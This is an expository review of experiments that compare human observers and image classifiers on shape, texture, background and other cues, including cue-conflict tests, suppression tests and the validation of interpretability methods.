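# Human perceptual tests and the cues that image classifiers use

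## What it means for a network to use a cue, and three ways to test it

An image classifier is a trained computer program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "dog" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules for sorting images during training. Measuring a network's accuracy does not reveal those rules. Vision scientists have long had the same difficulty with people, who recognise a dog at once but cannot say how. They therefore change one property of a picture, hold the rest fixed and record the effect on responses. Researchers now run such experiments on networks, on people, and on people who are shown an explanation of a network.

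### Networks, units and cues

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by links whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from other units and passes on a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. Image classifiers are usually trained on ImageNet, whose best-known version has 1,000 categories. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, date the breakthrough to 2012, when a network named AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images and then classified 50,000 new ones. The right label was missing from its top five guesses in 16.4% of cases, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best program. The best networks have since reduced that figure to below 1%.

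The experiments repeatedly use two network designs. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image, then combines the results over several layers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Many ViTs have an additional element, the class token, which collects information from the patches and is used to make the final decision.

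A cue is a property of an image that carries information about its category, such as outline, surface texture, colour or background. An ordinary photograph of a cow contains several cues (the outline, the hide, the grass) that all indicate the same category, so accuracy on ordinary photographs reveals little about which cues the network uses. Looking inside the network does not settle this either, because information can be present there without affecting the classification. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds and decoded each patch of a ViT separately. In some of the wrongly classified images, many patches still indicated the correct object, but the class token did not carry that evidence through to the classification.

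Interpretability methods are meant to help identify the cues a network uses. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to activate a chosen unit strongly, and people take it as a picture of what the unit responds to. An attribution map is a heatmap meant to show which parts of an image drove a unit or a decision. If the map for a cat photograph highlights the ears, the viewer concludes that the ears made the network classify the image as a cat, but this conclusion needs to be tested by experiment.

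### An ordinary trial

Psychophysics measures perception by changing a stimulus in controlled ways and counting people's responses. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) gives the timing of a typical trial. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to fix the observer's gaze. The image follows for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise, called the mask, for another 200. The observer then has 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 categories, and the whole trial takes 2.2 seconds.

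Standard classifiers pass information forward through their layers once, whereas the brain also has many feedback connections. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed each image briefly and followed it with a mask to limit this feedback and make the comparison between humans and networks fairer.

This is a forced-choice task because the observer must pick one of 16 answers. Blind guessing would in principle be right 1/16 of the time, or 6.25%, so an accuracy of 20% would be poor but well above chance. The 16 categories are everyday ones such as "dog", which ImageNet divides into over a hundred breeds. To give a network the same task, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities it assigned to the ImageNet categories within each of the 16, and took the one with the largest sum as its answer.

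Small details of the procedure can bias the result. In an influential earlier experiment, people answered by clicking on icons. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the icons were silhouettes and so might have encouraged people to answer by shape. They used written category names in alphabetical order instead. They also added a "not clear" button, so the choice was no longer strictly forced.

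Finally, a test needs a matched control, a stimulus equal to the test stimulus in everything except the property under test. Suppose an experimenter cuts a dog out of a photograph of a lawn and pastes it onto a random background, and a network's accuracy drops. Either the new background or the cutting and pasting could be the cause. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separated the two by also pasting each object onto a background from another image of its own class. The weakest ImageNet-trained network in the study scored 91.0% on intact images, 69.7% on these control images and 56.1% on random backgrounds. The mismatch between object and background therefore accounted for only 13.6 of the 34.9 points lost, and an experiment without the control would have overstated its effect more than twofold.

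### Three questions

People who ask what a network "looks at" may be asking any of three things.

- Does the network depend on the cue? This is a test of the network alone: change the cue and count the answers.
- Does an explanation let a person predict the network? This is a test of the person, who sees the explanation and then guesses how the network will classify new images. People who guess without the explanation provide the comparison.
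- Do the person and the network use the same cue? This is a test of both, on the same altered images.

A good result on one of these tests does not guarantee a good result on the others. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example. The task was to tell images containing a closed outline from images in which the main line stayed open. People were right 88.4% of the time and a CNN 99.95%. People still scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black, but the network fell close to chance when line colour or line width changed. Funke and colleagues then trained a restricted network that could use only small patches, 33 pixels across. It still got nearly 90%, largely by detecting the ends of short line segments, which shows that a network can do well on the task without following the line round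 to see whether it closes.

They concluded that the unrestricted CNN was probably not relying heavily on the same line ends as the restricted one, because it passed some tests that the restricted one failed. They also cautioned that failure on altered images does not prove that a network lacks the concept. The experiment does show that two systems can't be assumed to do a task the same way just because both do it well.

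People can predict a network's answers correctly even when the explanation they were given names the wrong cue. If a classifier responds to grass but people are told that it responds to the outline of the cow, they will still predict its answers perfectly as long as every cow in the test stands on grass. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this problem from machine translation. In its toy training data, all doctors are male and all males are doctors, so a unit that activates for one activates for the other. Only examples that separate the two can determine whether the unit stands for the profession or the sex, and the data contains none.

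Even well-established evidence that a network depends on a cue also does not help people unless the explanation conveys that dependence. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discusses two user studies of attribution maps. In one, which used a task of answering questions about images, the maps did not improve people's predictions of the network. In the other, the maps improved predictions only weakly. The networks must have depended on something, but the maps did little to convey it.

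Whether a network uses the same cues as people is also separate from how well its classifications are explained. An explanation could be excellent even if the network classifies by a cue that no person notices, and a heatmap could be misleading even if the network uses exactly the outlines that people use.

### Preference, reliance and sufficiency

Even the question about the network alone has more than one answer, because "uses" has more than one meaning.

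*Cue preference* is which of two cues determines the answer when they point to different categories. If *a* answers follow cue A and *b* follow cue B, the preference for A is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which leaves out answers that follow neither cue.

*Cue reliance* is how much accuracy on ordinary images falls when the experimenter removes a cue. Burgert and colleagues report it as a ratio, accuracy without the cue divided by accuracy on intact images.

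A cue is *sufficient* if it lets the network choose the right answer more often than chance when the other cues are removed. Sufficiency can be a fault as well as a strength. *Spawrious* (2023), a set of images for testing classifiers on misleading backgrounds, counts a background feature as harmful when it alone can make the network predict a category whose object is not in the picture.

The usual example is the thought experiment that opens *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), in which a network is trained on photographs that mostly show cows on green pasture and camels in deserts, and then misclassifies cows on a beach. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) refers to reports of similar errors in real models, which labeled an empty pasture "ox" and a cow in the desert "camel".

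The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A classifier labels each photograph as cow or camel, and two cues are available to it, the animal's shape and the background. In ordinary photographs, both cues are present and indicate the same answer.

| Images (invented example) | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 96% correct |
| Shape removed: a shapeless blob on the original background | 90% correct |
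| Background removed: the animal on plain grey | 90% correct |
| Both removed | 50% correct, which is chance |
| Conflict: cows in deserts, camels on pasture | 70% of answers follow the background, 30% the shape |

An experimenter who measured only preference would report that the network classifies by background. One who measured only reliance would find that removing either cue lowers accuracy by six points, and might report that neither matters much. One who tested only sufficiency would find that either cue alone raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, and would report that both matter greatly and equally. None of the three would have made a mistake. Reliance on each cue is low because the cues are redundant, so the network can use one when the other is removed. This redundancy becomes apparent only when both are removed and accuracy falls by 46 points.

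A very simple network would split 70 to 30 between two equally good cues if it gave larger scores to one of them. Suppose it computes a score for shape and a score for background, positive for cow and negative for camel, and answers according to the sign of their sum. For a cow, the shape score averages 1.28 with a standard deviation of 1, and the background score averages 2.39 with a standard deviation of 1.87 (for a camel, the averages are negative). If the scores vary independently and are normally distributed, each has the right sign 90% of the time. Their sum averages 3.67 with a standard deviation of 2.12, and has the right sign 96% of the time. When the cues conflict, the averages have opposite signs and their sum is 1.11 in favour of the background. That is about half a standard deviation, so the background wins 70% of the time, even though it is no more reliable than the shape. Burgert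 and colleagues make the same point more generally, that a cue may win a conflict because it is more salient, without being more predictive.

Real networks use both the object and the background, but they rely mostly on the object. Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models and found that removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When the object was painted out and only the background remained, six representative models averaged only 13.3% correct, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. When the researchers pasted objects onto other backgrounds, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairings than for the most related.

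Each measure also has a weakness. With more than two possible answers, a preference score does not show how often either cue works. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Measured reliance depends on how thoroughly the experimenter has removed the cue. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that a drop in accuracy reflects both the network's dependence on the cue and how much category information the alteration destroyed, so results from a light blur and a severe distortion are not comparable. Part of the long dispute over whether networks use shape or texture comes from confusing these measures.

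### What it takes to validate an explanation

An interpretability method that highlights the grass in a cow photograph makes, in effect, a claim about a cue. To validate the method is to show that such claims predict what happens when the cue changes. Leavitt and Morcos ask for hypotheses of the form "perturbing this should change that", which an experiment can refute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns the idea into a formula, for text rather than images. The explanation must yield a predicted change in the model's output before anyone runs the altered input, and the observed change must lie within a stated tolerance ξ of the prediction:

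|Δ observed − Δ predicted| ≤ ξ

Many attribution maps do not meet this standard because of how they are computed. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, compute associations relative to some reference, and these support causal claims only under assumptions that authors rarely state. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of claim and warn that evidence for a claim at one level does not justify a claim at the next. For the cow classifier, an association would be that a unit is active in photographs with grass. An intervention claim would be that removing the grass changes the classifier's answers on average over many photographs. A counterfactual claim would be that the classifier would have labelled this particular photograph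 "camel" if the grass had been absent.

The invented classifier shows why the claim must also specify the change to the image. Suppose a heatmap assigns 70% of a decision to the background. The classifier's accuracy falls by only six points on plain grey backgrounds, but when the object and background indicate different classes, it usually chooses the background's class. Someone who took the heatmap to predict a collapse in accuracy on grey backgrounds would be badly wrong, while someone who took it to predict the classifier's choice in a conflict would be right. The heatmap can't be validated until its makers commit to one of these predictions.

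*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that changes to the input belong to a family that training has prepared the model for. A classifier that was never trained on images of cows against flat grey may fail on one because the image is unfamiliar, whether or not it normally uses the grass. This test therefore also needs a matched control, an image that is equally unfamiliar but still contains the grass.

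## Images in which shape and texture disagree

The best-known measurement of cue preference in image classifiers comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested people and CNNs on pictures such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People nearly always answered by the shape ("cat"), while the CNNs mostly answered by the texture ("elephant"). Many researchers concluded that CNNs recognise objects by their texture. Later work has revised that conclusion, partly because the pictures favoured one cue over the other, and partly because the cue a network follows when the two conflict is not necessarily one it needs on ordinary photographs. The experiment is still the most widely used test of its kind.

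### Why the cues had to conflict

CNNs could classify images with scrambled shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lack the texture. These findings did not fit a common account of CNNs, in which early layers detect edges and later layers assemble them into parts and then whole objects.

Geirhos and colleagues began by removing texture from images. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and made greyscale, silhouette and edge-drawing versions of them. They also collected 48 pictures of texture alone, three per category. People and four CNNs recognised almost all of the photographs, greyscale versions and textures. The CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings.

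This could mean that CNNs need texture, or that they fail on line drawings because they were trained only on photographs. The experimenters wanted images that looked more like photographs and contained both cues, so they used style transfer.

Style transfer combines the layout of one image with the surface appearance of another. A program runs both images through a trained CNN, then adjusts the pixels of a third image until the activations it produces resemble those of the first image at each position, which preserves the layout. The correlations between units' activations, taken over the whole image, must also resemble those of the second image, which preserves the surface pattern regardless of where it occurs.

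The experimenters made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category (16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280). Their analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. They used only source photographs and textures that the four CNNs had classified correctly. Otherwise, a network might fail to answer "elephant" only because it could not recognise that patch of elephant skin.

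Ten people each saw all 1,280 images, which took 47 minutes plus breaks. Each trial followed the usual sequence. The main text gives the exposure as 300 milliseconds, but the appendix gives it as 200. The response screen showed a four-by-four grid of category icons. People were instructed to click on the category they saw and told that there was no right or wrong answer. The CNNs classified the same images into the same 16 categories.

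### The score and the original results

The result is a single number, called shape bias:

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a correct shape answer and "elephant" a correct texture answer. The preference score defined earlier applies to these answers, with shape as cue A.

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Most later studies use ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, for comparison. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest to a species of lemur and the black swan.

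Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. People told to ignore texture and report shape gave almost the same answers as the original group. People told to ignore shape and report texture still gave mostly shape answers. Geirhos and colleagues took this as evidence that people use shape by default and find it very hard to ignore.

They then tested whether a CNN could learn to rely on shape. They gave every ImageNet image the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on these images. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. It was also more robust to almost every image distortion they tried, except blurring. They concluded that the bias toward texture came from the training data, not the design of CNNs, though popular summaries often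 omit this conclusion.

### How training moves the score

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced the preference for texture to particular features of the training. To check whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn, they first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture, once to identify the shape and once to identify the texture. The cleanest comparison used large letters built from small copies of another letter, because the shape and the "texture" in these images differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

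Random cropping during training is one cause of the texture preference. Networks are usually trained on crops that are enlarged to full size and may cover as little as 8% of the original photograph. Such a crop of a dog often contains fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues used crops from the centre of the image instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and it also rose in the three other CNNs.

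They also altered the colours of training images, blurred them and added noise. The effects accumulated, as the ResNet-50 results show. Each row adds one change to those above it, and the last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
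| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + stronger alterations | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The shape and texture columns show how many images the ratio leaves out. The standard network gave neither the shape nor the texture category for about 40% of the images, so its score of 19.5% describes only the other 60%. The share of images with neither answer hardly changed from the first row to the last, so in this case shape bias rose because shape answers replaced texture answers. Shape answers more than tripled and texture answers fell by half, but accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped by 5.5 points.

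The network's design mattered less. A version of ResNet-50 that replaced convolution with attention between neighbouring positions scored 20.2%, against 23.2% for the ordinary version. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates, scored 20.3%. The training task had some effect. An AlexNet trained to tell how far an image had been rotated scored 47.0%, compared with 29.8% for one trained on the usual categories. For SimCLR, a method that trains without category labels, the image alterations seemed to matter more than the task. A network trained with SimCLR scored 37.0%, while one trained in the ordinary way with the same alterations scored 40.4%.

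Hermann and colleagues also looked for shape information inside the networks. They froze ImageNet-trained networks and trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or texture category of a conflict image from the activations in a given layer. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, they could identify the shape in 66.2% of images and the texture in 80.9%. In AlexNet, the figures were 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture. Yet ResNet-50's classifications matched the shape in only 16.3% of images, and AlexNet's in only 19.3%.

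The comparison is not quite fair, because the linear classifiers were trained on conflict images and the networks were not. Still, the classifiers could not have been so accurate if the networks contained no shape information. Shape was also harder to decode from the layers after the last convolution, which suggests that the final stages of classification discard some of this information. A network can therefore represent shape quite well and still have a low shape bias, much as the ViTs of Bersch and colleagues had correct evidence in their patches that did not reach the final decision.

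### Three flaws in the design

Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when they disrupted local shape than when they smoothed texture. They argue that three features of the original experiment made CNNs look more dependent on texture, and people more dependent on shape, than they are.

Some of the texture images also contained colour or shape cues. Elephant skin is grey, so a network that answers "elephant" may be responding partly to colour, and a score with only two outcomes, shape and texture, can't show this. Man-made objects are a worse problem, because few of them have a surface pattern of their own. Geirhos and colleagues instead used photographs of many such objects side by side, so their "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles. Style transfer then copied pieces of the objects' contours into the new picture. A network that answers "bottle" on seeing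 small bottles is using shape in the ordinary sense, even though the repeated bottles arguably fit the experimenters' definition of texture as a pattern with the same statistics across the image.

Kim and colleagues tested how well style transfer had separated shape from texture. For many ImageNet-trained networks, they checked whether the categories that were easy to recognise in the conflict images were also easy in silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the "shape" of conflict images correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. Accuracy on the "texture" also correlated with the shape measures. So the supposed shape cue consisted largely of local contours, and the texture cue contained some shape information.

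The texture also covered the background. In one of the original images, an airplane with a clock texture, the clock pattern fills the sky around the plane. A CNN combines evidence from all positions, so texture can influence its answer from a larger area.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides direct evidence that the background matters. The experimenters blanked out the texture around the object and left the object as it was. The scores of the same networks moved substantially towards shape, and for ordinary networks the gain was as large as the one that training on stylised images produces on the standard test. A blank background also makes the outline easier to see, so weaker texture may not account for all of the change.

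The objection that the silhouette icons biased people towards shape is the least well supported of the three. Burgert and colleagues' experiment with written names contained no conflict images, so the size of the effect on the original result is unknown. The bias would matter most when people were unsure what they had seen, and they were often unsure about the texture. According to a reanalysis by Hermann and colleagues, people told to report texture were right only 14.2% of the time, when guessing would give 6.25%.

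### New images and a different measure

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test called REFINED-BIAS. In an online survey, 66 people judged the new images and 22 others judged the old ones. Each person answered 100 questions, half on shape and half on texture.

The researchers measured agreement between observers with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the proportion of pairs of observers who gave an image the same label, and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 no more agreement than chance. The table also gives accuracy for people and for the average ImageNet-trained CNN choosing from its full set of labels.

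| | Old images, shape | Old images, texture | New images, shape | New images, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (κ) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| People correct | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| CNNs correct, full label set | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

The figures for people on the old images cast doubt on the score of 95.9%. Suppose an observer with no preference recognises the shape in 78% of images and the texture in 42%, independently, and picks one at random when both are recognisable. This observer would give the shape answer in about 62% of trials and the texture answer in 26%, for a shape bias of 71%. With the 14.2% from the original laboratory in place of 42%, the shape bias would be 89%. Much of the difference between 50% and 95.9% could therefore come from textures that people could not recognise. The 14.2% may overstate the problem, though, since the shapes may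 have distracted people who were trying to report texture.

The new images come from 20 categories. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. To make a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from its boundary, and rearranges them. Each category has 300 source photographs, and there are 6,000 images in all. The researchers then removed poor examples by hand, although their main results also held when they skipped this step.

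Kim and colleagues also changed which answers count. The original scoring considers only the 16 categories. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the scoring ignores "rabbit", which is not one of the 16, and may credit the network with "cat". Scored this way, CNNs on average got 20% of shapes and 30% of textures right on the old images, compared with 4% and 21% over the full label set. Kim and colleagues regard the restricted figures as distorted. The restricted figures have some merit for comparing networks with people, because people also had only 16 answers to choose from and both should be given the same task. The full label set is better for finding out what a network would do in normal use.

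The last change is to the score. Because a ratio treats 8% against 2% the same as 80% against 20%, Kim and colleagues report a separate sensitivity for each cue, based on how high the network ranks the right label:

shape sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/rᵢ

Shape sensitivity is the average of 1/rᵢ over the N shape images, where rᵢ is the rank of the right label for image i. An image contributes 1 if the right label ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/100 if it ranks hundredth, so a near miss counts for more than a complete failure. Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. Preference for shape is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

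BagNet-9 provides a simple check because it is restricted to patches nine pixels across, which show very little of an outline. Its sensitivity was 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. The standard ResNet-50 scored nearly the same for shape (0.56) and texture (0.57), whereas the old test gives it a shape bias of 22%.

The tests differ most strikingly for adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to mislead it. The ResNet-50 with one of the strongest forms of this training had a shape bias of 74% on the old test, but on the new images its sensitivities were only 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture, both lower than those of the standard network. A developer who saw only the old score would think the network had become good at recognising shapes. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues stored networks' numbers with less and less precision, accuracy on photographs and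 both sensitivities fell, but shape bias on the old test rose.

### What the replacement does not measure

Each REFINED-BIAS image contains only one cue, so no image shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. In the terms defined earlier, the test measures whether each cue is sufficient, although Kim and colleagues maintain that it still measures preference, and more precisely than before. A network could be equally sensitive to shape and texture on their own and still follow texture whenever the two conflict, much as the invented cow classifier usually followed the background.

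The two sensitivities also come from different categories, so a network that happens to be good at strawberries and poor at hourglasses will appear to favour texture, whatever it does with other objects. The choice of categories also affects the conclusions. Kim and colleagues validated the test on 32 versions of ResNet-50, and checked whether four families of training methods that should increase the preference for shape did so. All four did, with p-values of 0.018 or below. On categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four effects was statistically significant, and adversarial training, which they had expected to have no effect, now had one. They take this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but it is equally a reason not to extend the results to the many ImageNet categories that are not distinctive.

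They also criticize the old test for giving conflicting results about whether a preference for shape makes networks more accurate. Networks with a higher shape bias tend to be less accurate on ordinary photographs when the design is fixed and the training varies, but more accurate when the training is fixed and the design varies. However, Hermann and colleagues had already found both patterns, and the two are compatible. Better designs may extract more of every cue, including shape, while training that damages texture removes information that is useful on ordinary photographs.

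### What survives

The conflict test measures whether an observer favours shape or texture when the two disagree, but only on images in which the observer can recognise both cues. Many of the original images do not meet this condition. The source pictures were ones that the CNNs recognised, but blending them can hide a cue. In one example from Kim and colleagues, elephant skin covers a keyboard so thoroughly that the keyboard is unrecognisable. A fairer version would keep only images in which people and networks can both name the two cues, confine the texture to the object, and report the shares of shape, texture and other answers alongside the ratio.

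The score does not measure how much a network depends on texture in ordinary photographs, so it does not show that CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture. Defenders of the original finding can still make a narrower case, because people and CNNs saw the same images, yet people chose the shape category more often and CNNs chose the texture category more often. Unreadable textures might explain much of the human score, but they can't explain the CNNs' choices.

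The background does not fully explain the CNNs' preference for texture either. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control without style transfer, in which they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the surroundings white. The 32 people who saw these images still favoured shape, and the CNNs still favoured texture, though less strongly than before. However, Geirhos and colleagues warned that shape and texture were harder to tell apart in these images.

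The original paper had also said that training can change the preference, so evidence of this does not count against it. Burgert and colleagues argue against an inherent texture bias in CNNs, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to ImageNet and reduced it by changing the images. Hermann and colleagues' changes to training also raised accuracy on sketches, where texture was of little help, from 22.4% to about 30%, so the score changed along with performance on a separate test.

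## Removing or isolating one cue while the rest is matched

Suppression experiments measure how much a network relies on a cue in ordinary photographs. Researchers weaken that cue, leave the others as intact as they can, and see how much accuracy falls. Burgert and colleagues concluded from such an experiment that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, the contours of an object's parts. Jiang and colleagues then ran a similar experiment, tried to equalise the damage done to each cue, and concluded that CNNs rely more on texture. Both sets of measurements may well be right, because the two groups altered the images differently.

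### How to weaken one cue

A suppression test measures the reliance ratio defined earlier, the share of its accuracy that a network keeps without the cue. This ratio overstates how well a classifier with few categories does without the cue, because guessing alone keeps its accuracy up. A two-category classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% keeps 78% of its accuracy but only half of its advantage over guessing. To compare datasets with different numbers of categories, Burgert and colleagues therefore subtracted the chance level from both accuracies before dividing.

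To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of equal squares and shuffled the squares. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 3 × 3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide. These are often large enough to hold a whole part, such as a dog's head, so shuffling them mainly destroys the overall outline, or global shape. A 6 × 6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide and breaks up the parts too, which removes local shape.

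The researchers weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives more weight to neighbours of a similar colour. Fur and grain blend into smooth patches, but the boundary between a dark dog and a pale wall stays fairly sharp. As an alternative, they used Gaussian blur, which averages neighbours regardless of colour and so softens the boundaries too. Converting an image to greyscale removes its colour.

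Burgert and colleagues checked these operations on 800 ImageNet photographs with four measures. They used two as proxies for texture, local variance (how much brightness varies within small windows) and high-frequency energy (the share of the image made up of rapid changes in brightness). The other two are proxies for shape. Edge similarity compares the edges in the original and altered images, and gradient correlation compares where and in which direction brightness changes. An unaltered image scores 1 on all four measures.

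| Alteration | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Shuffling, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The bilateral filter leaves about half of the fine detail, while shuffling leaves a fifth or less of the shape scores. A box blur, which averages all pixels in a square equally, smooths more strongly but also removes more shape. It cut high-frequency energy to 0.15 and edge similarity to 0.44. Shuffling's perfect texture scores can't show whether the new seams add fine detail to the image, because Burgert and colleagues capped the measures at 1.

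### What people and networks kept

Twenty people each viewed 50 photographs from each of the 16 everyday categories. They saw each photograph only once, in one of five versions: original, without global shape, without local shape, without texture or without colour. This prevented them from recognising an altered photograph because they had already seen the original. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Every 100 trials, as an attention check, people were told which object was coming and asked to click on a different one.

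The networks classified the same images. The table gives the share of accuracy that each observer kept.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
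| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT (a ViT trained only on ImageNet) | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (a ViT trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost 72 points without local shape and only 20 without texture, which is the main evidence against a texture bias. But it lost slightly more without texture than without global shape, so someone who takes "shape" to mean the whole outline could still say that this network relies on texture at least as much as on shape. The case against texture bias depends on counting local features, such as a dog's eye or the edge of its ear, as shape. That use of the word is reasonable, but readers of the original claim did not always have it in mind.

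Training made a large difference. The two ResNet-50s have the same design, but without local shape the one trained with the modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy and the other kept 28%. The modern recipe trains for longer and alters the training images more heavily, for instance by erasing rectangles or pasting a piece of one photograph into another. A network trained this way has already seen many images with artificial straight edges, so it may cope with shuffled squares partly because they are familiar, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. EfficientNet kept only 24% despite modern training.

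CLIP came closest to people, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions encourages human-like use of cues. But CLIP also learned from 400 million captioned images, far more than ImageNet contains, so the captions may not be the reason for the similarity. DeiT came within three points of CLIP on local shape without captions.

The rule for scoring the networks affects the comparison with people. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category more than half of the probability. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the network's top answer instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, one point less than people. The ranking of the cues did not change, but the gap between people and a good CNN almost disappeared. Neither rule matches the human task exactly, because people could also click "not clear".

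### What shuffling adds to an image

Shuffling moves parts of the object, but it also adds a grid of false edges to the image. To control for these edges, Burgert and colleagues shuffled an image, copied the thin strips along the seams and laid them over the original image. The object stayed in place behind a visible grid.

| Grid | Basic ResNet-50, grid lines only | Basic ResNet-50, shuffled | ConvNeXtV2, grid lines only | ConvNeXtV2, shuffled |
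|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 95% | 92% | 99% | 98% |
| 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% | 96% | 86% |
| 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% | 91% | 35% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the false edges alone do not explain the losses, and the table supports that conclusion. But the edges do explain much of the loss for the basic ResNet-50. On the 8 × 8 grid, it lost 93 points when the squares moved and 46 when only the lines appeared. Some of those 46 points reflect real damage to shape, since the lines also interrupt the object's contours.

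The main experiment used a 6 × 6 grid, but the control has no result for that size. The lines accounted for 42% of the loss on the 4 × 4 grid and 49% on the 8 × 8 grid. If the share was similar on the 6 × 6 grid, rearranging the squares accounted for about 37 to 42 of the 72 points the basic ResNet-50 lost. That is still about twice what it lost without texture, so local shape would still matter more than texture, but by a smaller margin.

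Small squares also contain plenty of information about the category. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that BagNet-33, which uses patches 33 pixels wide, has an ImageNet accuracy of 61%. The basic ResNet-50 probably did so badly on 37-pixel squares because it had never learned to use them out of order, not because they lacked useful information.

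### Photographs that a network helped to choose

For most categories, Burgert and colleagues used the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. There were too few of these for airplane, knife and oven, so they added others by hand.

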